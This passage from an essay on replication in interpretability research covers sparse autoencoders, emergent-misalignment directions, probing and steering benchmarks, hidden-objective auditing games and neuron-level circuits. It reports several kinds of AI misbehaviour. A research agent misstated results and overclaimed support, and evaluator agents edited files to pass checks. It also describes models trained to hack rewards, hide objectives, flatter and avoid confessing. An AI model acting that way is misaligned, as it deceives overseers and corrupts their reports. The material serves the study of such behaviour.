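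Song and colleagues think that better choices of architecture and training can fix much of the disagreement. They rely partly on a theorem. Suppose that every list of activations is a sum of $k$ features, that the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly, and that no two different combinations of $k$ features give the same sum. With enough varied data, only one dictionary will then fit, apart from the order and scale of its features. In artificial data made to meet these conditions, TopK autoencoders recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard ones. But autoencoders don't rebuild a real language model's activations perfectly, and nobody knows how many features there are. When the autoencoder was given 160 features for data that had only 80, it still recovered the true ones well, at 0.95, but two runs agreed only at 0.77. So disagreement between runs may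 partly come from giving the autoencoder more features than the data has.

*Aligned Training* (2026) changed the training procedure and got more similar dictionaries from different seeds on a Gemma model. Longer training also helps, but only up to a point. In *Unstable Features*, the share of features that almost never recurred fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

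That study also supports an explanation between the two readings. The features that failed to recur lay in a region of the activation space that did recur. Similarly, you can describe a position in a city by its distances north and east or by distances along two diagonal streets, and the two descriptions cover the same ground without sharing any directions. The researchers tested the idea on artificial data in which 80 features pointed in varied directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, while features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

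I therefore expect better training to remove part of the disagreement, and some of the rest to be a matter of convention. Higher agreement is also not always an improvement. If a training rule always chose north and east over the diagonals, every run would agree, but the chosen directions would be no more faithful than before. Nanda's rare features agreed across seeds at 0.96 but didn't represent anything.

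For assessing a claim about one feature, whether that feature recurs matters more than the average for the whole dictionary. The direct way to check is to train a few more autoencoders. Lim and colleagues offer a screen that needs only one training run, from which it uses six statistics. Given one feature that recurs and one that doesn't, it ranks the recurring one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its neighbours in the dictionary. Features closer to their neighbours were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the stable ones.

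### AI agents that rerun the research

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents built on Claude Code to rerun experiments from 30 interpretability projects. Human evaluators took an average of 2.2 hours per project to do the same job. Ten of the projects were by human researchers, including the one on function vectors. An AI research agent had produced the other twenty, half of them repeats of well-known studies and half attempts at open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. One evaluating agent reran each project without seeing its report, and another compared the results.

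More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. These rates sound worse than they are, because a project counted as failing if it failed a single check in any of three evaluations, and the checks covered redundant code and missing software as well as wrong results. Human projects passed 79% of the individual checks, and AI projects passed about 75%.

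Some of the failures were serious. In one repeated study, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another, it was supposed to confirm a known circuit, a set of components that together do a task. It wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent recalled the published answer from its training data. If so, an AI system may agree with a famous result because it recalls the paper, even when it has run the experiment.

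The evaluators also need checking. They agreed with human judges on more than 80% of the checks, caught 67 of the 87 problems the humans found, and reported 51 others. But the human judges had written the study, and early versions of the agents sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. The method looks most useful for finding code that doesn't run and numbers that don't match, which human reviewers seldom have time to look for.

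### Changing the method and keeping the claim

In a conceptual replication, the team first writes down the claim in a sentence that doesn't mention the method that produced it, then a rival explanation for the original result. Next it changes the part of the method that the rival explanation depends on. For example, if the rival explanation is that the sparsity penalty creates the feature, the new method can't use a sparsity penalty. As in psychology, the team should also check beforehand that the new method works on an easy case, and say what outcome would count against the claim.

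Research on emergent misalignment shows both the value and the limits of replication. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Within months, several teams using different methods had reported directions in a model's activations that control this behaviour.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary text. They compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these features by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Ten features stood out. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature,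 was normally active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

Soligo and colleagues used a difference of averages. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) writes one version of this calculation as

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h^{\,\text{mis}}_{i,\ell} - \bar h^{\,\text{al}}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

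where the two terms are the average activations in layer $\ell$ over a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt $i$. Soligo's team reported that models trained on different harmful datasets gave very similar directions, mostly with cosines above 0.8.

Chen and colleagues calculated "persona vectors", which are also differences in activations. They compared a model's activations when it was told to be evil with its activations when it was told to be kind, so they could find the direction without any harmful training. They then showed that harmful training moves a model's activations along that direction.

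| Route | Source of the direction | Rival explanation that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | ordinary text, before the harmful training | the direction only summarises the style of the misaligned answers |
| Difference of averages | misaligned and aligned answers | the autoencoder or its sparsity created the direction |
| Persona vectors | instructions to be evil or kind | the direction is only a trace of one harmful dataset |

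Together, the three routes make a good case that some direction can both increase and decrease the behaviour. It is also less plausible that a random direction would have the same effect. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested directions from four model families. Random directions of the same strength changed at most 2 of 115 outcomes, while the real ones changed between 21 and 51, though the result for Gemma was borderline.

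### What the three routes still share

All three methods look for a single direction and test it by pushing the model along it, so none would easily reveal whether the behaviour needs several directions at once. Two of them use the same calculation with different contrasts. The three weren't entirely independent either, since the OpenAI paper cites Soligo's work to support its approach.

They also share a way of measuring misalignment. Wang and colleagues took their 44 test prompts from Betley's team, though they used a stricter judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies have kept the original paper's evaluation, and that the misalignment rates it produces depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. The evaluation can also mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. When Domingues and colleagues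 measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, they found that models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently.

The data mattered even more. The datasets behind Soligo's finding all contained bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Li, Dai and colleagues repeated the calculation with other kinds of data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In an Olmo model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, when they rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the new direction's similarity to the original was 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, whereas removing the model's own direction made it less misaligned.

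These results count against a single misalignment direction common to all the datasets, at least in those models. They are harder to reconcile with the OpenAI result, because the toxic persona feature was more active in every misaligned model that Wang's team examined, including the ones trained on code. Part of the explanation may be that a difference of averages includes everything that differs between two sets of answers. Suppose two models share a change of length 1 along one direction, each also has a change of length 3 specific to its own data, and all three changes are at right angles. The two differences of averages then have a cosine of only 0.1, although both contain the shared direction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives this explanation some support, because most of the autoencoder features that changed most in its four misaligned models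 related to things like conversation structure and single tokens. But a shared direction hidden in this way doesn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made matters worse.

Li and colleagues also doubt the "persona" part of the explanation. In their models, the prompts most similar to the harmful training data produced the worst answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and misbehaviour. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern. A direction can control a behaviour without explaining how training produced it, so agreement that the direction controls the behaviour is weak evidence about how the behaviour arose.

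The claim that one can steer emergent misalignment along a direction now looks fairly solid, especially for models trained on bad advice, but the claim that every such model uses the same direction does not. Researchers discovered this by changing the format of the training data, which the early comparisons had kept the same, without having to find a fault in the three methods.

### What should carry over to another model

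Disputes like this are easier to settle if researchers say beforehand what they expect to find elsewhere. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a component of one model might correspond to a component of another:

- *Functional*: it does the same job.
- *Developmental*: it appears at a similar point in training.
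- *Positional*: it sits in a similar place, such as the middle layers.
- *Relational*: it interacts with other components in the same way.
- *Configurational*: it occupies a similar region of the weights or activations.

Trott tested this on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. So a claim about when these heads develop would have generalized well, but one about which layer they are in might not have.

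The same list clarifies the dispute about emergent misalignment. The claim that some direction controls the behaviour is functional, so different models can support it even if their directions have nothing else in common. When Li and colleagues changed the format, the claim that failed was the configurational one, that the directions from different datasets are the same.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two models solve a task in the same way, which doesn't require anyone to describe that way first. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. Then they ask whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the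 other model. If the two models work alike, the answer should be a coin toss. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ the number in which the model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

A coin toss gives $s \approx n$ and a score near 1. If the model's own variant always wins, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on models whose procedures they knew. They built small transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, each using one of six hand-written procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model scored 0.01. Sun and Toneva then tested the score on a task in which a model reads a sentence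 that names two people and ends with "John gave the drink to", and has to supply the other name. Earlier researchers had concluded that GPT-2 and Pythia models do this differently. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

Two groups that have explained different models could use such a score to judge whether they should expect their explanations to match. But to make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier work to identify the parts of each model that the task doesn't need, so a mistake in that work would carry over into the score. A high score also can't show that either group's explanation is right, because it compares only the models.

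## Testing against simple baselines and known answers

A result can hold up under every kind of replication and still be useless, because a simpler tool would have given the same answer. A faithful description of a network may also take too long to obtain, or may not bear on the question somebody is asking. Stephen Casper, who complained about reinvention in the field, told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that exploring what networks do can be very valuable, but nobody can tell how valuable until somebody applies the knowledge. He therefore wanted more benchmarks and practical applications alongside basic research.

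Researchers can test a method's usefulness in two ways. They can choose a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compare the method with the simplest tool that does the same job. Or they can plant a property in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to use the method to find it. Sparse autoencoders have now been tested in both ways, so the results show what can happen after a widely praised convergence.

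### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. The probes used a model's activations at the last token of a text to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. The team used 113 datasets and, for most of the work, the model Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. For each question, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines, which included logistic regression, used the raw activations.

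With many autoencoders to choose from, one of them will beat the baselines on the test data by luck. The team therefore imitated somebody who picks a method on validation data and only then learns how it does on the test data. If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_{B \cup S}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_B), \qquad m_X = \arg\max_{m \in X} \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m)$$

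where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The benefit can be negative, because an SAE probe may look best on the validation data and then do worse on the test data. On average it was slightly negative. The imaginary user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up a little worse off.

That isn't very surprising when data are plentiful and clean. The team had expected SAEs to help when data are poor, since a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one of the answers rare, flipped up to half of the labels, or tested on different kinds of text from those used in training. On average, SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions. One feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French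 ones, where guessing would give 0.5. Nothing in its description indicated that it wouldn't activate on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines. They had used a single dataset, and had taken each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest activity, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team had tried hard to find a strong baseline. The team also wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more credible.

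### Google DeepMind lowers its priority

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's request. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. They trained the probes on some of these disguises and tested them on others.

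An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even in unfamiliar disguises. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new disguises, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It did worse than a probe on the original activations, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded information about harmful intent.

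The team reasoned that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check SAEs against, but that SAEs should already make something new possible if they will one day help with ambitious tasks. The team would not have changed its priorities over one disappointing task, but other groups had reported failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the successes with clear baselines mostly came from rather contrived settings. So the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

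The team still saw some use for SAEs. SAE features had helped them notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as requests that ended in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. They removed these differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe won on data that SAEs had helped to clean, although the team thought they could have found the problem without SAEs.

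### The steering contest

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 to compare methods for detecting concepts and for steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe both parts. For detection, the AxBench team generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four baselines beat the SAE, including logistic regression and simply asking a language model. For steering, a method had to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into the answer to an ordinary request. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($f$), following the request ($r$) and including the concept ($c$), and the overall score was

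$$\frac{3}{1/f + 1/r + 1/c}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero for any of the three marks makes the whole score zero. This penalises a method that steers the model so strongly towards a concept, such as bridges, that its answers become nonsense. Prompting the model to mention the concept and fine-tuning it to do so both score higher than SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs, partly because the public labels for the features were poor. They made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. A feature got the label "baseball" if its activity picked out the posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best-matching features from each site and chose a steering strength for each one, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. On several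 sites, the features roughly matched AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but prompting still did better.

This is an improvement, but the comparison favours SAEs in two ways. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with features that matched a tag unusually well. Their result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but not that it will contain one for the concept a user wants. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, so the new ones may have been easier.

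Jørgensen and Hansen chose the labels mostly from where a feature was active, yet steering with the feature came close to prompting on the score for including the concept. They also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, but this made only a modest difference. The score is good evidence that the labels are faithful, even though steering did worse than prompting overall. As a practical tool, steering with features does what they call "controlled damage" to the model.

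### How separate the critics were

The negative results also converge, so the earlier checks apply to them too. Kantamneni's team, the DeepMind team and the AxBench team all worked mainly on Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-authored both probing studies. A weakness peculiar to Gemma Scope could have affected all three teams' results. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results with the same autoencoders, which suggests that AxBench's low score for SAEs came partly from how the AxBench team used them.

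But the three studies used different tasks and baselines, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model with another group's autoencoders. Together, the studies are therefore clearly stronger evidence than a single study, but weaker than three independent ones.

### Potts's criticism and a reply

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and co-author of AxBench, argued in 2026 that the problem is sparse coding itself. Requiring sparsity stops an autoencoder from simply copying its input, but it also makes the reconstructed activations less accurate. Increasing sparsity therefore makes the features look more readable while making them less trustworthy.

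Perfect copying wouldn't solve the problem either, because the features aren't unique. An autoencoder could represent a concept with one feature at strength 4, or with two identical features at strength 2 each. Both give the same rebuilt activations and the same sparsity penalty. Song and colleagues' theorem describes conditions under which only one dictionary fits, but Potts thinks real models are unlikely to meet them.

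He also doubts that SAEs discover concepts as freely as their supporters suggest. If a concept is missing from an SAE's fixed-size dictionary, researchers have to train another SAE to tell whether the language model lacks the concept or the first SAE missed it. Potts estimates that the computing for Gemma Scope's training alone would cost over \$200,000, and says that thousands of small supervised probes could be cheaper than one large SAE. Researchers also tend to adjust the settings until the features they expect appear, which he regards as informal supervision.

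Potts had warned in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs too early, with no record of successes to justify it. Much of the enthusiasm came from a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a feature and Claude kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, but Anthropic had not compared this with simply prompting the model. Potts says negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders made similar criticisms, and then the field turned too strongly against SAEs. He helped develop a rival family of methods that learn directions from interventions, so he is not a neutral observer, but he concedes that those methods can also find structure in random networks.

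Peng and colleagues give the strongest reply. In the tests SAEs failed, they point out, researchers supplied the concept and checked whether a method could detect or produce it. Plenty of tools can do that, but few can list concepts that nobody has thought to ask about. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE fitted to representations of the headlines gives a list of readable features, and the researcher can look for those that predict clicks. The answer may be as familiar as surprise, but the researcher didn't have to guess it first. OpenAI's team found the "toxic persona" feature in a similar way, by comparing a model before and after training.

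This answers part of Potts's criticism. If a feature is only a source of hypotheses, it matters less that another dictionary would have divided the activations differently, because a further experiment can test each hypothesis. A concept missing from the dictionary is still a problem. Discovery also needs its own baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that, in one dataset, texts written by AI tended to end with a full stop and texts by people with a space. They found they could have learned this by running a plain logistic regression probe over ordinary text and looking at where it responded most. They granted that such a probe gives one blended direction, whereas an autoencoder can separate several. Kempf and colleagues reported in 2026 that simple baselines using language models are also competitive for comparing models.

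### Models with a planted secret

Testing whether a method can discover something requires a case where the answer is known, but not to the investigators. Casper had co-developed an early version, a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans that researchers have planted in a network. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, ran a more ambitious auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards models, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

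Four attempts are too few to show which tools matter, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so they may win less often with other models. An outside auditor would also seldom have the training data.

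In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The team ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

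| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up chats, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

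The three best tools need no access to the network's internals. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Their best result was on a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, where they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but three other tools raised them to 14 or 15.

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for auditing, among other uses, so this result weakens their position. It isn't decisive, because the agent was responsible for some of the failures. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE produced features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have investigated those features. The SAE tool also used activations from only 50 general prompts, which may not bring out a behaviour that appears in unusual situations.

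Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that arises during ordinary training could be more diffuse. In their tests, success varied widely with how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On that harder group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with no tool, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

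A tool that does best on one kind of model with planted behaviours may fail on another, and success on either is weak evidence that it can find behaviours nobody planted. If planted behaviours are easier to find than unplanted ones, a tool's failure to find them is more informative than its success.

### The record of steering vectors

Steering vectors have a similar history. Several groups proposed them in 2022 and 2023, usually calculating them as the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts, much as Soligo's team calculated misalignment directions. The method takes little compute and often has a visible effect, which helps explain why so many groups adopted it. But if a vector is calculated from honest and dishonest examples, and the honest ones are also shorter or more formal, the vector will partly reflect length or formality too.

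According to Jørgensen and Hansen, all the methods that steer by adding a direction did rather poorly in AxBench. Plain vectors can still beat SAEs, as they did in the test of answering in a chosen language. But asking a model to mention a topic works better than steering it to do so.

Researchers also can't reliably use a sparse autoencoder to check what a steering vector contains. The vector is a difference between activations, so it doesn't resemble the activations the autoencoder was trained on. It may work partly by reducing some concept, but the autoencoder's feature strengths can't be negative. A vector rebuilt from the autoencoder's features often loses its effect on the model.

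Sheshadri and colleagues tested two kinds of steering vector, and their results depended heavily on the contrast used to build each one. The first kind contrasted honest responses with dishonest ones. Models steered with it often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads and did worse than it did with no extra tool. The second kind contrasted openings that tend to draw out a confession with ordinary openings. It was among the best of the tools that use a model's activations and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, though the tools with a helper model did better overall.

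Steering vectors are still useful for experiments that prompting can't replace. In the work on emergent misalignment, researchers used steering to test a claim about the model's activations, which they could not have tested with a prompt that produced the same behaviour.

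## A full example: the return to neurons in 2026

By 2026 simpler tools had outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at probing, steering and auditing, and several groups had gone back to neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. The turn to SAEs had started from the view, stated in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers at Stanford and the AI lab Transluce, at the start-up Goodfire, and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic have reported more or less the opposite. Nobody knows yet which view will last, so we have to apply the checks to this convergence without hindsight.

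### Circuits made of neurons

The neurons in these studies are not quite the ReLU neurons of 2023. Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\;w_{\text{out}}$$

to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the list of numbers that the layer reads, the three $w$'s are lists of weights, and Swish is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor works like a gate, staying near zero unless its input is positive. The second can have either sign, so the same neuron can push the stream along $w_{\text{out}}$ or in the opposite direction. Researchers often treat these two signs, or poles, as separate units.

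Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how few neurons are enough for a simple piece of grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". The team ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top $k$, and set every other neuron to its average activation. If $m$ is the strength of the preference for the right verb, the circuit $C$ of surviving neurons scores

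$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The team also did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, which should destroy the preference. About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model, came close to a perfect result on both tests. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

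Neurons had looked much worse in earlier circuit studies, partly because those studies used the wrong baseline. They treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but each coordinate is a sum of contributions from all the neurons in the layer. The architecture doesn't make these coordinates more meaningful than any other directions, and circuits built from them need about 100 times as many units.

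The rest of the gap came from the ranking. The plain way to estimate a neuron's effect is to multiply its activation by the gradient, but a gradient describes only small changes, and a network's response to larger ones curves. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging gradients over several steps, ten in this study, and is still noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which swaps the curved operations for straight ones that give the same result on the current input. For instance, it holds the attention weights fixed. If $x'$ is the same sentence with the noun changed from plural to singular or the reverse, the score of a neuron with activation $v$ is

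$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial\, m(M_{\text{straight}})}{\partial v}$$

RelP also adjusts the credit it assigns in products. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. Value times gradient credits 6 to each factor, or 12 in total, so RelP halves both credits to make them add up to 6.

RelP is based on layerwise relevance propagation, the same family as the saliency methods that ignored a network's later layers. Those methods had that fault because they left out negative contributions, which RelP keeps. More importantly, the team used RelP only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so a bad ranking would have produced a bad score.

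The team then reproduced a known result. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and approximate what the MLPs compute, to study how a model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora's team found 257 important neurons and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into the six groups that the earlier study had reported, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital.

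This is close to a conceptual replication, with another model and another kind of unit. The evidence is weaker because the team picked the groups by hand, knowing which ones to look for. The intervention results are harder to explain by hand-picking. When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the top answer; intervening on the group for the general idea of a state did not. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

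### From a few tasks to most neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata claimed much more in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. He estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's small model had scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

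The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron activates strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, based on fairly small samples. He warns against relying too heavily on any of these figures, and says he kept one mainly because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without it.

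*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts and uses a small network, the router, to choose a few experts for each token. For every token, the team kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

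They also traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

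The last two tests are more demanding than the first. The first uses random text as the contrast, so a description can pass by getting the topic roughly right. Such a vague description is unlikely to let anyone produce a stronger activation than the strongest one found in 10 billion tokens. A judge that does well on the first test can also do badly on ordinary text. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time on both activating and random passages, and the neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand. Then only about 2% of the ordinary passages it flags will strongly activate the neuron.

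In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in its Transformer Circuits Thread. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens gives a direction that indicates how ready the model is to report that word. Researchers calculate each direction by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. Using the lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

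### Four measures of a clean neuron

All of this work supports the slogan that neurons are interpretable, but the groups measured different things.

| Study | Language model | What counts in favour of neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | a few of them are enough for one task | about 200 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | the texts that activate a pole share one main job | about 90% of poles |
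| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | a neuron plays few distinct roles in circuits | one dominant role for most neurons |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | a neuron does not add two unrelated concepts at once | about 99% of sampled cases or more |

How many functions a neuron appears to have can depend on how we measure it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. People used to call such a neuron polysemantic because unrelated subjects activate it, but it has a single function if we judge it by what it adds. A circuit analysis might find two modes, since different earlier neurons presumably recognise the two subjects. Cammarata would probably also accept that the neuron has one function, because he found that many "unrelated"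 activations of the *Titanic* neuron came just before the word "boat".

Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons will have two such poles, and even those two poles may have different jobs. Counting poles may be right for a gated network, but the result isn't directly comparable with the figures from 2023.

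The two teams also use "sparse" in different senses, so either result could be true without the other. Arora's team needed about 200 neurons to preserve a preference between two verbs, with the others held at their averages. Goodfire's team set neurons to zero and tried to preserve all of the model's predictions, which takes far more neurons.

By Patinkin's test, these are related findings with different central messages. The claim that all of them could have contradicted is roughly that when a neuron has a large effect, people can usually describe that effect. This is a real finding, and it goes against what many researchers expected. It doesn't imply that a network has no superposition, or that reading its neurons would explain everything it does.

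### How separate the groups were

The two Goodfire papers share an author, a company and a thesis, so they count as one group. The other two groups have their own ideas and experiments, but also some links:

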